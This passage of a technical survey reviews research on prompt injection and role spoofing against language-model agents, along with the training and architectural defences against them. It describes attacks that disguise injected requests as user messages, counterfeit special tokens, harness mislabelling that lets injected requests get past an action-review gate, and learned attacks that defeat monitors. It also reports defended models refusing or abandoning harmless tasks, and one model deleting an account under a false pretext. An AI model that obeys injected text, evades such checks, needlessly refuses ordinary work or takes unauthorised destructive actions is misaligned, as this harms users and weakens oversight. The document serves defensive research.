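The two papers disagree about style. Ye and colleagues claim that style is the dominant cue to a passage's role, and that attackers control this cue and the two others they report. One is a plain statement of who is speaking. The other is position: the later a passage comes in a long system prompt, the less it registers as system text, even after the researchers insert more system labels. Edelman and colleagues read Ye and colleagues as proposing that style alone determines the role, which would mean that counterfeit markers around random text have no effect.

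The disagreement is therefore about how much each cue counts, and the evidence favours a mixture of cues that varies between models. Ye and colleagues probed open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, while Edelman and colleagues questioned newer commercial ones. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separately varied the position, role and label of conflicting instructions and found differences even among open models. In most conflicts, every Qwen model followed later lines over a policy placed first in the system message, whereas gpt-oss mostly followed the policy when it acted.

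### Impersonating the user in agent tasks

Spoofing that combines content and structure works on the leading commercial models. Edelman and colleagues tested this with office tasks from AgentDojo. In the control, the user asked the agent to perform the attacker's task. In the attack, the same request arrived inside a tool result, disguised as a message from the user. Taking the ratio of the two success rates accounts for tasks that the model would refuse or fail at no matter who asked.

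| Model | Ratio | Request in a tool result | Request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

A ratio near 100% means the disguised request worked about as often as a real one, not that nearly every attack succeeded. Claude Opus 5, for example, carried out the disguised request in under a third of cases. Its ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error.

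These figures come from tests with a permissive threat model, in which the attacker could put any characters into the tool result and the software passed them on unchanged. The tokenizer still prevented the text from producing real special tokens. AgentDojo normally *escapes* tool results, rewriting certain characters so that they cannot pass for formatting. Edelman and colleagues repeated the test with escaping on two models. In AgentDojo's usual format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack did not work on Claude Opus 5. In another common format, the ratios were 82.6% and 83.6%. Escaping can help, but its effect depended heavily on the format, and nobody has reported results with escaping for the other four models.

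He and colleagues got a very different result when they tried counterfeit chat formatting on their six coding agents. The formatting achieved three of the 13 objectives on Gemini CLI and none on the other five agents. Their attacks asked the agent to run openly malicious code, which a model may refuse no matter who asks. Some models also recognised the formatting as a trick. Edelman and colleagues corrected for refusals because they wanted to measure impersonation, not harm.

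### What training against one cue does to the other

Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations to see how these habits develop. User and tool messages contained different mixtures of tokens, and the right reply depended on which type of message came before it. Training had three stages, loosely modelled on how developers produce a chat model.

In the first stage, most conversations had no markers, and a tenth had markers made of ordinary tokens. The second stage used clean conversations with genuine special tokens. The resulting model was almost perfect on clean conversations and ignored counterfeit markers, but text that resembled another role misled it.

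The third stage trained the model against that mistake. Half the conversations contained a message with the wrong role's content, together with the correct reply. The model learned to resist misleading content, but counterfeit markers now misled it even on their own, and the two together still usually did. It had switched from relying on content to relying on markers, without learning which markers were genuine. This is the problem with η again, because neither of the last two stages contained counterfeit markers.

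A test on a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, points the same way. Before any extra training, it gave the wrong answer on every spoofed example, whether the spoofing used content or markers. The researchers then made two versions and tested each on spoofed messages of types it had not seen:

- The version trained against misleading content was right on all the new content examples. It was right on none of those that imitated Qwen's own markers, and on 36.2% of those that imitated other formats.
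- The version trained against counterfeit markers was right on all the new marker examples and on none of the content examples.

The experiment shows that protection against one kind barely transfers to the other. It doesn't show that training cannot cover both, because neither version was trained on both at once. Edelman and colleagues accept that training on the spoofing they studied may eliminate it, though they expect other forms to remain.

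### Detecting a mismatch

The software around a model records the role it gives each message, so it can detect spoofing by comparing that record with the role the model assigns internally.

Asking the model who sent a passage worked well until the tool result also contained an instruction to lie about its source. The check then flagged almost none of the spoofed messages on Gemma 4 31B and only 25% on Qwen3.5-27B. Edelman and colleagues next trained probes to distinguish tool text from everything else. Their one important change to Ye and colleagues' method was to train on whole conversations instead of single messages. They were surprised that the best training conversations consisted of random tokens and contained no attacks.

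The detector raises an alarm if any token in a tool result scores too high as something other than tool text. Using the highest score rather than the average prevents an attacker from hiding a spoofed message in a long, harmless document. On types of spoofing it wasn't trained on, the detector caught more than 99% of the attacks that had misled the model at least once in eight runs. It raised no false alarms on about 2,150 clean runs and conversations. Probes trained directly on examples of attacks did worse, as did the best of more than a hundred probes based on Ye and colleagues' design.

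Even if those 2,150 clean cases were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%. At that rate, an assistant that handles 10,000 tool results a day could raise about 14 false alarms daily. The tests also did not include attackers who adjust their text to evade the probe, and such attackers defeated many earlier defences.

The detector detects only impersonation. If the sender of the contract email asks for the file in their own name and the assistant obeys, the model may have identified the role correctly throughout. The false account number in the second email doesn't involve impersonating the user either.

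### When the marker or the label is wrong

The correct rule relies on untrusted text never producing a special token. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) show that software for running open models can turn characters in a tool result into genuine special tokens. To measure how much the tokens themselves matter, they gave models the same forged text once with special tokens and once with ordinary tokens, controlling for the difference in length.

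Removing the special tokens lowered the attack success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. For harmful actions on Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from about 98% to 40%. Genuine markers therefore strongly influence these models, which is hard to reconcile with the broadest version of Ye and colleagues' claim that style overrides labels. The results for Qwen3-8B fit their claim better. Removing the tokens changed its rate by at most 8 points, because the model usually inferred the forged boundary from the text. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the difference for harmful actions grew to 50 points.

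Operators can set the tokenizer to treat markers in untrusted text as ordinary characters, but the standard option covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In 255 of them, the option missed tokens that mark tool calls or tool results. Closing this gap would not stop attacks, because an attacker who searched for substitute markers came within 2 to 12 points of the original success rate.

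The role label can also be wrong before the model receives it. The *harness*, the software that runs the agent, sometimes copies text from one conversation into another. For example, when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the harness may present the assignment to the second agent as a user message. If the first agent took the assignment from an untrusted file, a stranger's words are labeled as the user's. Stored goals and scheduled tasks can be mislabeled in the same way.

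He and colleagues demonstrated this with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. When Codex read a file containing an instruction to start a server with an obvious back door, it recognised the danger and refused. A second agent that received the same request as a user message started the server. Across all six coding agents, such attacks achieved all 13 objectives within ten attempts, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 32% to 100%. Labelling the request as a user message may not explain the whole difference, because the second agent also starts without the first agent's context, including anything suspicious the first agent found.

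Three of the agents could use an action gate, in which another model reviews each proposed action. The attacks still achieved all 13 objectives with this gate in use. In the server example, the reviewer classified the action as high risk but allowed it because the record appeared to show that the user had approved it. Even a model that followed the correct rule perfectly would make the same mistake, and a detector that compares the model's reading with the recorded role would find no mismatch. To prevent this, the harness would have to keep a record of the text's original source whenever it copies the text.

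## Training models to obey only trusted instructions

Labels showing where text came from help only if the model gives them the right weight. Developers try to teach this by training models on examples in which different sources conflict. He et al. point out that ordinary training already teaches some of it, because models learn from many recorded conversations in which the assistant almost always does what the system prompt requires. However, a wrong label does more harm when the model gives labels more weight.

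### StruQ

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare prompt injection with a trick from the early telephone network. A tone of 2,600 hertz on the voice line signalled to the exchange that a caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to make the same tone, so callers could use it to get free calls. The eventual fix was to carry control signals and voices on separate channels. StruQ is meant to give language models a similar separation, with one input for the developer's prompt and another for data.

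The system has two parts. The first is a *front end*, an ordinary program that receives the prompt and the data separately and joins them with separators made of reserved tokens. It also removes anything in the data that could pass for a separator. The second is a model trained on this format. The researchers start with a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and train it on standard examples of instructions and good responses. In some examples, they add an extra instruction to the data, but the correct response still answers only the prompt.

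Chen, Piet and colleagues tested the result on Llama and Mistral models with at least 15 types of attack. They assumed that the attacker knew the prompt and the format but could change only the data. Every attack written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time, and the models lost little or no general ability. Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, the defence reduced the success rate from 97% to 9% for an attack that another language model writes and refines, and from 97% to 58% for an attack that uses the model's own gradients to search for effective wording.

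The front end follows fixed rules, so an engineer can check that it removes every counterfeit separator. There is no equivalent check that the model will ignore every instruction after a genuine separator, and the 58% shows that it often does not. StruQ therefore resembles a parameterised query only until the text enters the model.

### SecAlign and Meta SecAlign

StruQ shows the model a good response to each example. SecAlign, which Sizhe Chen and others introduced later in 2024, also shows it a bad one. Each example consists of an input *x* with an injected instruction in its data, a preferred response *y*⁺ that answers the user's request, and a rejected response *y*⁻ that obeys the injection. SecAlign uses *direct preference optimisation*, a general method for training on such pairs. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, set out the quantity that the training minimises, which in simplified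 notation is:

Loss = −E[ log σ( β log( *p*(*y*⁺ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − β log( *p*(*y*⁻ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ) ) ]

- *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y* for input *x*, and *p*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability from a frozen copy made before the training. Their ratio is above 1 if training has made the response more likely.
- The first logarithm measures how far training has raised the preferred response, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Subtracting them shows how far training has favoured one over the other.
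- β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. Li and Zhao used 0.1.
- σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm gives a large loss when that number is small, and E takes the average over all the examples.

At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, σ rises only to 0.53 with β at 0.1. To reach 0.9, the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Modest changes to each token's probability can produce a shift that large, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Even so, a small β allows training to change the model a great deal.

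The formula does not specify why one response is better. Its value can also fall when training makes the rejected response less likely without making the preferred one more likely. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on how the developers write the response pairs.

Meta SecAlign applies the method to larger general-purpose models and adds a role called "input" for untrusted text, alongside the system and user roles. Meta reported that no attacks succeeded on two benchmarks, but adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues did succeed.

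Li and Zhao criticise the new role as circular, arguing that developers must know which text is hostile before they can label it. Developers do not need to know this for tool results, such as a retrieved email, because the harness tracks which text came from a tool and can label all of it as input. The criticism does apply to a document that the user pastes into a message, because the software may have no record of where the document begins.

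Li and Zhao also ran the model on 97 AgentDojo tasks with every tool result labelled as input. It completed 89.7% of them and never refused or gave a warning, although about a quarter of the tasks contained phrases typical of attacks. They conclude that the label produced no defensive behaviour. However, a model that had learned to ignore injected instructions and continue with the user's task would also give no refusals or warnings. They do not report how often the model carried out an injected instruction in this test, which would be needed to tell the two cases apart.

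### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ trains a model to ignore every instruction in its data. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) wanted OpenAI's models to follow some of those instructions. They rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is *aligned* with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a system message sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request that it speak Spanish is aligned. A *misaligned* instruction may contradict the higher-ranked text or be unrelated to it. An order to sell a car for $1 contradicts the system message, and a request to explain the Navier–Stokes equations is unrelated. The model should ignore misaligned instructions when it can, and refuse when it cannot otherwise continue.

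To create training examples with aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and place the parts at different levels. The model learns to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, it learns to respond as if it had never seen them.

Tasks such as translation need a further step because the model has to process the injected instruction without obeying it. The researchers generate answers using a system message that warns against following instructions in the text. They discard the answers in which GPT-4 judges that the injection worked, then train the model on the rest without the warning. The model learns to behave as if the warning were always there.

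They used these examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with a version trained without them. Resistance improved by up to 63% on attacks of the kinds covered in training and by up to 34% on kinds left out, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than web browsing. Explaining the hierarchy in a system message worked much less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests in two tests where those requests were designed to resemble attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still succeed against it.

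The training is stricter about tool results than the definition of an aligned instruction requires. Wallace and colleagues mention a web page link that invites readers to click for a match score, and an assistant looking for the score should follow it. But their training examples treat every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. An invoice assistant that learned this perfectly would not quote reference 4417 when a supplier asked for it, so the hierarchy has the same limitation as StruQ at its lowest level.

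According to Chen, Piet and colleagues, OpenAI used the hierarchy in GPT-4o mini. Many other models still fail to put the system message first. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave models a random 16-character code in the system prompt and told them never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, then tried to talk each model into revealing the code, and succeeded at least once with 296 of the 363 models in a public catalogue. The researchers had discarded 17 of the other 67 and still listed 50 as pending, so the result does not show that any of the 67 is secure. The catalogue includes cheap and specialised models whose developers may never have trained them on a hierarchy, and one success does not show how often a model would fail.

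### Later hierarchies

OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the four-level rule in terms of sets. Let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the system message, and let *B*ᵢ be the responses still allowed after that level. At the start, every response is allowed. Then

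*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they have none.

So a lower-ranked instruction narrows the assistant's options when it is compatible with everything above it and has no effect when it isn't. This rule handles the supplier's reference number well. Read literally, though, it also has the assistant obey the email that asks for a contract, because the assistant can pay the invoices and forward the contract without breaking any of the user's instructions. A rule that only resolves conflicts does not stop an injection that adds a task. Wallace and colleagues avoid this problem by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned.

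Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces responses and training makes the successful ones more likely.

1. A prepared task supplies a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it.
2. An attacking model writes a lower-priority message, observes whether GPT-5-Mini fails, and revises the message within a limited number of attempts.
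3. GPT-5-Mini produces several responses to the final message, and the program scores them.

The checking program matters because a model can learn to get high scores from a language-model judge without obeying the instruction. The tasks would be easy without the conflicting instructions, so a low score reflects a failure to rank the instructions rather than a lack of ability.

Across 16 tests, average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It rose from 44% to 100% on a fixed internal set of prompt injections, and from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2. The model's accuracy in resolving conflicts between developer and user rose from 83% to 95%, but its accuracy on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%. The model also became slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

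*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and notes that no earlier published method went beyond three or four. Three levels can conflict in three pairs and five levels in ten, so testing only system against user instructions covers a smaller share of the possible conflicts as levels are added. The method also includes the severity of a violation in the preference loss, treating violations near the top of the hierarchy as more severe. However, violations of higher levels do not always cause more harm. A tool result that gets the assistant to send a contract to a stranger overrides only the user, but it may do more damage than breaking a minor platform rule.

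### Shortcuts

A model can get StruQ's training examples right by ignoring any instruction after the separator. It might do nearly as well by ignoring whichever instruction comes last, or any text that contains typical attack phrases. Ordinary training gives it no reason to prefer the first rule. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, express the risk as an inequality:

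I(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ I(intent(*x*); *z*)

Here *z* is the training label, benign or attack, and I measures how much information one variable gives about another. The inequality holds when some surface feature φ of the input, such as position or wording, predicts the label much better than the writer's intent does. A model can then reduce its loss by learning the feature.

They tested StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3 and Mistral for three such shortcuts. To test the first, position, they put two harmless questions in one prompt. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the StruQ version of Llama-3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the undefended model refused 0.5% and 4%. The SecAlign version of Mistral refused 1.1% and 89.6%. This is strong evidence that the models had learned to reject text that came later, since position was the only consistent difference between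 the two questions.

The evidence that single words make trained models refuse harmless prompts is weaker. Li and colleagues report that one word common in attacks can raise false refusals by up to 50%. But the largest increase, from 9.1% to 58.5%, was in LakeraGuard, a separate filter that screens text before the model receives it. On 113 harmless prompts containing such words, the trained models refused at most 12 percentage points more often than the same models without a defence, and the SecAlign version of Mistral refused none.

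The third claim is that the defended models do badly on topics missing from their defence training. Li and colleagues support it with a fall in average accuracy on three sets of academic questions. But nearly all of these averages match the ones from the two-question test, so they include the second questions, which the models refused because of their position. On the first questions, which give a cleaner comparison, StruQ lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 60.0% for Llama-3 and from 45.5% to 29.9% for Mistral. The models did lose some general ability through the training, but the experiment does not show that unfamiliar topics were the reason.

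### Agents that fail at the first step

Li and Zhao then gave defended models tools and the 97 AgentDojo tasks. They recorded whether the model's first output, produced before it had received any tool result, was a usable action. In later steps, they inserted harmless but attack-like phrases into about 30% of the tool results. They stopped each task after ten steps.

| Model | Defence | Failed at first step (%) | Completed task (%) |
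|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 3.1 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 77.3 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 47.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.1 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 76.3 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 46.4 | 1.0 |

The StruQ models mostly produced malformed actions, while the SecAlign models mostly refused. When asked to find a quarterly report, one SecAlign model replied that it could not access files, although its system prompt listed the tools for doing so. The software treats a refusal as an error and asks again, and Li and Zhao argue that the model then keeps refusing until the steps run out. That fits Mistral with SecAlign, which completed only one task, but Llama-3 with StruQ must usually have recovered, because it completed 80.4% of the tasks despite failing at the first step on more than three-quarters of them.

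The high failure rates may also reflect how Li and Zhao trained the models. In their example of a SecAlign pair, the user asks for the contents of a file that contains an injected command. The preferred response says the model cannot execute instructions from files, but doesn't list the contents. This rewards the model for abandoning the user's task, whereas SecAlign is meant to teach it to follow the user's request instead of the injected command. Their StruQ models used ordinary XML tags instead of the original's reserved tokens. Meta SecAlign, the only defence they tested as released by its developers, failed at the first step on only 5.2% of tasks.

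Li and Zhao also report that defence training can make a model easier to attack. In one example, somebody asks the model to demonstrate an account-deletion feature "as part of QA testing" by removing a particular user. The undefended Llama-3 refuses because it cannot verify the authorisation, but the StruQ version deletes the account. Across all the test's attacks that used a misleading pretext, the StruQ version complied 78% of the time and the undefended model 22%.

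The 78% is therefore not the rate at which the model deleted accounts. The two are easy to confuse because Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, present the figure and the account deletion together to argue that training cannot make an agent's actions safe. The rate also comes from a set of 289 attacks that the researchers chose because defended models had failed on them. They selected 160 because an undefended model refused and a defended one complied, and the other 129 because those attacks got past several defences. Such a set can show what kinds of failure exist, as Li and Zhao acknowledge, but not whether defence training makes models less safe overall.

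Developers can change the training data to discourage some shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues included tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message says is not confidential. A model that relies on the shortcut fails these tasks. A developer who measured only resistance to attack would have left them out, because robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, when the researchers removed them. But removing them also lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness from 77.3% to 61.3%.

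### Training as one layer of defence

None of the main methods is claimed to stop every attack. Chen, Piet and colleagues write that StruQ is not yet fully secure, and Wallace and colleagues expect developers to combine their training method with other safeguards, such as asking the user to approve certain actions. The case for training is that it makes attacks slower and less likely to work, and that other safeguards can catch some of the attacks that still get through.

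Guo and colleagues tested this with 127 paid attackers, who could revise their attempts and received a bonus for succeeding. An attacker made about 33 attempts per task against the original GPT-5-Mini and succeeded on 36.2% of tasks, compared with about 52 attempts and 11.7% against the trained model. Adding a *monitor*, a second copy of the trained model that checked each response for violations, lowered the success rate to 7.1%. These figures describe one person working on one task, so a product that many people attack would fail more often. The tasks involved simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret, and the test did not cover attacks on agents through tool results.

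Making attacks more laborious deters attackers less when they can automate the work. Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack their finished one, and its success rate rose steadily during training, though considerably more slowly when the monitor was in place. Against fixed attacks, by contrast, extra safeguards added little to the trained model's robustness while reducing its ability by more, and some even made it less robust. A developer who tested only with fixed attacks might therefore drop a safeguard that helps against adaptive ones. Because the monitor and the model it checks are copies of the same model, text that misleads one may also mislead the other.

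## Building trust labels into the model's architecture

A model trained with StruQ or SecAlign still relies on markers in the sequence to tell which text is untrusted. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that only a few tokens carry this information, so its influence may fade over a long document. The harness stores each message separately, so it could give the model a second list containing a trust label for every token in the sequence. The sender of the contract email could not change these labels, even by including a counterfeit marker in the text.

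An ordinary model has no input for such a list, so developers have to change the model's calculations to use one. They can change how the model first turns tokens into numbers, how it moves information between tokens, or what happens between its layers.

### Adding a vector for each role

A language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of several thousand numbers. The word "send" gets the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. Wu and colleagues add a second vector, the *segment embedding*, which depends only on the token's role:

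input for token *m* = *e*(*x*ₘ) + *r*(*h*ₘ)

Here *x*ₘ is the token and *h*ₘ is its role: system, user, data or the model's own output. The function *e* looks up the token's ordinary embedding, and *r* looks up the role's vector. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with (3, 1) for "send", (0, 1) for the user role and (1, −2) for data. The word would enter the model as (3, 2) in the user's request and as (4, −1) in an email. The model learns the four role vectors during fine-tuning. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, they add only 16,384 parameters to a model with billions.

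Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on ordinary instructions and responses, then tested it with four fixed attacks designed to make it output the word "hacked". With special tokens around the data, the model resisted 50.6% of attacks on average. With role vectors it resisted 66.4%, and its resistance to the most effective attack rose from 7.2% to 40.4%.

After attacks were added to the training examples, both versions resisted more than 99% of test attacks. But the test attacks came at the end of the data, much like those in training. When the researchers put attack text at the beginning as well, the version with special tokens resisted 82.9% of attacks and the version with role vectors resisted 90.3%. Both had probably learned in part to ignore text in a certain position, the same shortcut Li and colleagues found in StruQ. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers limited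 robustness against adaptive attacks.

### Rotating the embeddings of data

*ASIDE* replaces the learned vector with a fixed rotation. The software leaves the embeddings of instructions alone. It splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*)

In the two-number example, "send" stays at (3, 1) in the user's request and becomes (−1, 3) in an email. The two versions have the same length and are at right angles, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation turns every data token the same way, so the distances and angles between data words do not change, which can preserve the relations between their meanings. The rotation adds no parameters, but an existing model has never processed rotated embeddings, so developers have to fine-tune it after adding the rotation.

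The researchers fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples that contained no attacks. Compared with the same models trained with special tokens and an explanatory prompt, the rotation raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Utility changed little, though one measure of it fell for Mistral. The average success rate of fixed attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injected documents, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on attacks taken from StruQ's tests.

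Two experiments on Llama 3.1 8B suggest why the rotation helps. With the rotation, a linear probe distinguished instructions from data perfectly at the input and still did well in later layers. With segment embeddings, the probe also began at 100% accuracy but later fell to about the level of an ordinary model. In the second experiment, the researchers removed the rotation from only the planted instructions. The model obeyed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself caused part of the resistance.

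In the same tests, segment embeddings gave almost no average improvement over special tokens and a prompt, which conflicts with Wu and colleagues' results. Both teams tested Llama 2 13B, so the choice of model does not explain the conflict. The baseline in *ASIDE* may have been stronger, since it combined the tokens with an explanation, and the two teams used different training data. Each team also found that its own method worked best. It is therefore unclear whether segment embeddings work better than well-chosen markers.

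### A gate on each attention head

A label in the embedding marks which text is data, but the model still has to learn how to treat that text. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the label to control how information moves between tokens.

A transformer moves this information through *attention heads*. Llama-3.3-70B has 64 of them in each of its 80 layers. As the model processes a token, each head gives every earlier token a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and collects information from the tokens in proportion to their shares. Shilov and colleagues multiply each token's weight by a learned *gate* before the head calculates the shares:

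*a*ⱼ = σ(*g*ⱼ) exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σᵢ σ(*g*ᵢ) exp(*s*ᵢ)

- *a*ⱼ is the share of attention that token *j* receives.
- *s*ⱼ is the score the head would have given it anyway.
- *g*ⱼ is a learned number that depends on the head and on the labels of the two tokens, the one being processed and token *j*. The function σ turns it into a gate between 0 and 1.
- The sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens the head can use, so that the shares still add up to 100%.

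Suppose an attention head would normally give 60% of its attention to an email and 40% to the user's request. Multiplying the email's weight by a gate of 0.1 and the request's by a gate of 1 gives 0.06 and 0.40. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the email about 13% of the attention and the request about 87%. If both gates were 0.1, they would cancel out and the shares would stay at 60% and 40%.

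The gate reduces the email's influence on this head without removing it. With a gate of 0.1, an email that would otherwise have received 99% of the attention still gets about 91%. An attacker could also cancel this gate by finding text that raises the head's score by about 2.3, because exp(2.3) is about 10.

Each token has one of three labels: trusted, untrusted or template, which marks the tokens of the chat template. Each attention head has nine gates, one for each pair of labels, so Llama-3.3-70B has 46,080 in total. Shilov and colleagues trained only these gates, using the same type of response pairs as SecAlign, which trains 349 million parameters on the same model.

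Most heads learned to reduce their attention to untrusted text, but a minority learned to increase it. Giving every head the same gate works less well than letting each head learn its own. When the researchers cut the weight of untrusted text to about a tenth throughout gpt-oss-20b, 1.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded and the model completed 50.8% of its tasks under attack. With learned gates, 1.1% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 59.6% of its tasks.

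The heads that increase their attention to untrusted text seem to help the model detect injections. In a test where the model had to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, the undefended gpt-oss-20b reported 11.0% of them. It reported 28.2% with only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, but 3.1% with all the gates. A model with the full defence may ignore the contract email without warning the user that somebody tried to obtain the contract.

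### Comparing the gates with SecAlign and ASIDE

Shilov and colleagues compared their method with SecAlign, using Meta's released SecAlign model for Llama and training a SecAlign version of gpt-oss-20b themselves. In the main attack, called RL-Hammer, they used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to rewrite injected instructions. The attacker model had access to the target's responses but not its weights. They trained it on 310 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of agents that use tools, and tested it on 100 others. An attack counted as successful if the target's first tool call named the attacker's tool.

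The table shows the highest success rate that any of these attackers reached, along with several measures of ability. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Model | Undefended | SecAlign | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success of the learned attack | gpt-oss-20b | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| Highest success of the learned attack | Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |
| Correct answers on MMLU-Pro, five examples given | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 |
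| Correct answers on MMLU-Pro, five examples given | Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3 | 16.1 | 54.8 |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | Llama-3.3-70B | 53.7 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | Llama-3.3-70B | 33.7 | 41.7 | 18.3 |

Fixed attacks would have hidden the difference on gpt-oss-20b, because at the same reasoning setting they failed against all three versions.

The 10% and the 1% came from attackers trained against SecAlign. Attackers trained against the gated models themselves reached only 3% and 0%, although training against the target would normally be an advantage. Shilov and colleagues think these attackers succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. The one trained against the gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded in 3.2% of its training attempts, compared with 80.2% for the one trained against SecAlign. This evidence is still better than that in *RAISED*, whose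 attacker received no useful signal, because attacks learned on other models also mostly failed against the gates. But an attacker with a better starting point might succeed much more than 10% of the time.

An attacker who has the model's weights can do more. Shilov and colleagues took an existing attack that uses the weights to search for effective text, and had GPT-5.6 Sol revise it over 50 rounds specifically to defeat the gates. The revised attack eventually succeeded on half the test cases against every version. Reaching that success rate on AgentDojo took about 6 × 10¹⁶ calculations against the gates and 2.2 to 2.3 × 10¹⁶ against the other two versions. On InjecAgent, it took 3.2 to 3.6 times as many calculations against the gates as against the others.

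A roughly threefold increase is a real difference between the methods but a small obstacle in practice. One Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ such calculations a second at its peak, so 6 × 10¹⁶ would take about a minute at that speed and only minutes at a fraction of it.

### What each defence does to ordinary use

The gates' advantage is clearest when a prompt contains worked examples before the real question. SecAlign's Llama model solved 92.2% of school mathematics problems with no example but 2.0% when the prompt contained one, often answering the example instead of the question. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, its score with five examples rose from 16.1% to 54.0% when the researchers put each example in a separate turn of the conversation. The model still had the knowledge but had learned a habit of answering the wrong text.

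The habit also affected longer conversations. In one, the user asked about Thai food, then how to make chocolate chip cookies, and then why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie. SecAlign's model answered the second request with a pad thai recipe and the third with "Now, let's get back to cooking". The gated model learned from similar examples but did not develop this problem. Its gates act only on differences between labels, so they can change little in a prompt where all the content is trusted. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training examples might also have prevented the problem in SecAlign.

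In tests on agent tasks with Llama, both defences cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 23.1% to about 2% or less. But on AgentDyn, which has harder and more open-ended tasks, the gates reduced the share of tasks completed from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. A developer choosing between them would have to weigh the gates' lower completion rate on difficult tasks against SecAlign's vulnerability to learned attacks.

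ASIDE did worst with tools. With ASIDE, gpt-oss-20b completed about 10% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 63% without a defense. In 79 of 95 tasks, it never obtained a tool result. For example, when a user asked for everything on an online to-do list, the model wrote that it was fetching the list but made no tool call.

Shilov and colleagues, three of whom had helped develop ASIDE, had to adapt it for this test. Its developers had designed it for single exchanges on models that do not reason before they answer, and had listed longer conversations as future work. Shilov's team generated new training examples with reasoning and tried eight versions, none of which completed more than 11% of the tasks. When they gave the model one version's training without the rotation, it completed 64%. So the rotation, rather than the training alone, destroyed the model's ability to use tools, at least with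 the amount and kind of training they tried.

### Editing activations instead of retraining

Other methods leave the model's own weights unchanged and alter its activations wherever the software has marked text as untrusted. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, a paper first released in August, does this with a small trained network in front of nearly every layer:

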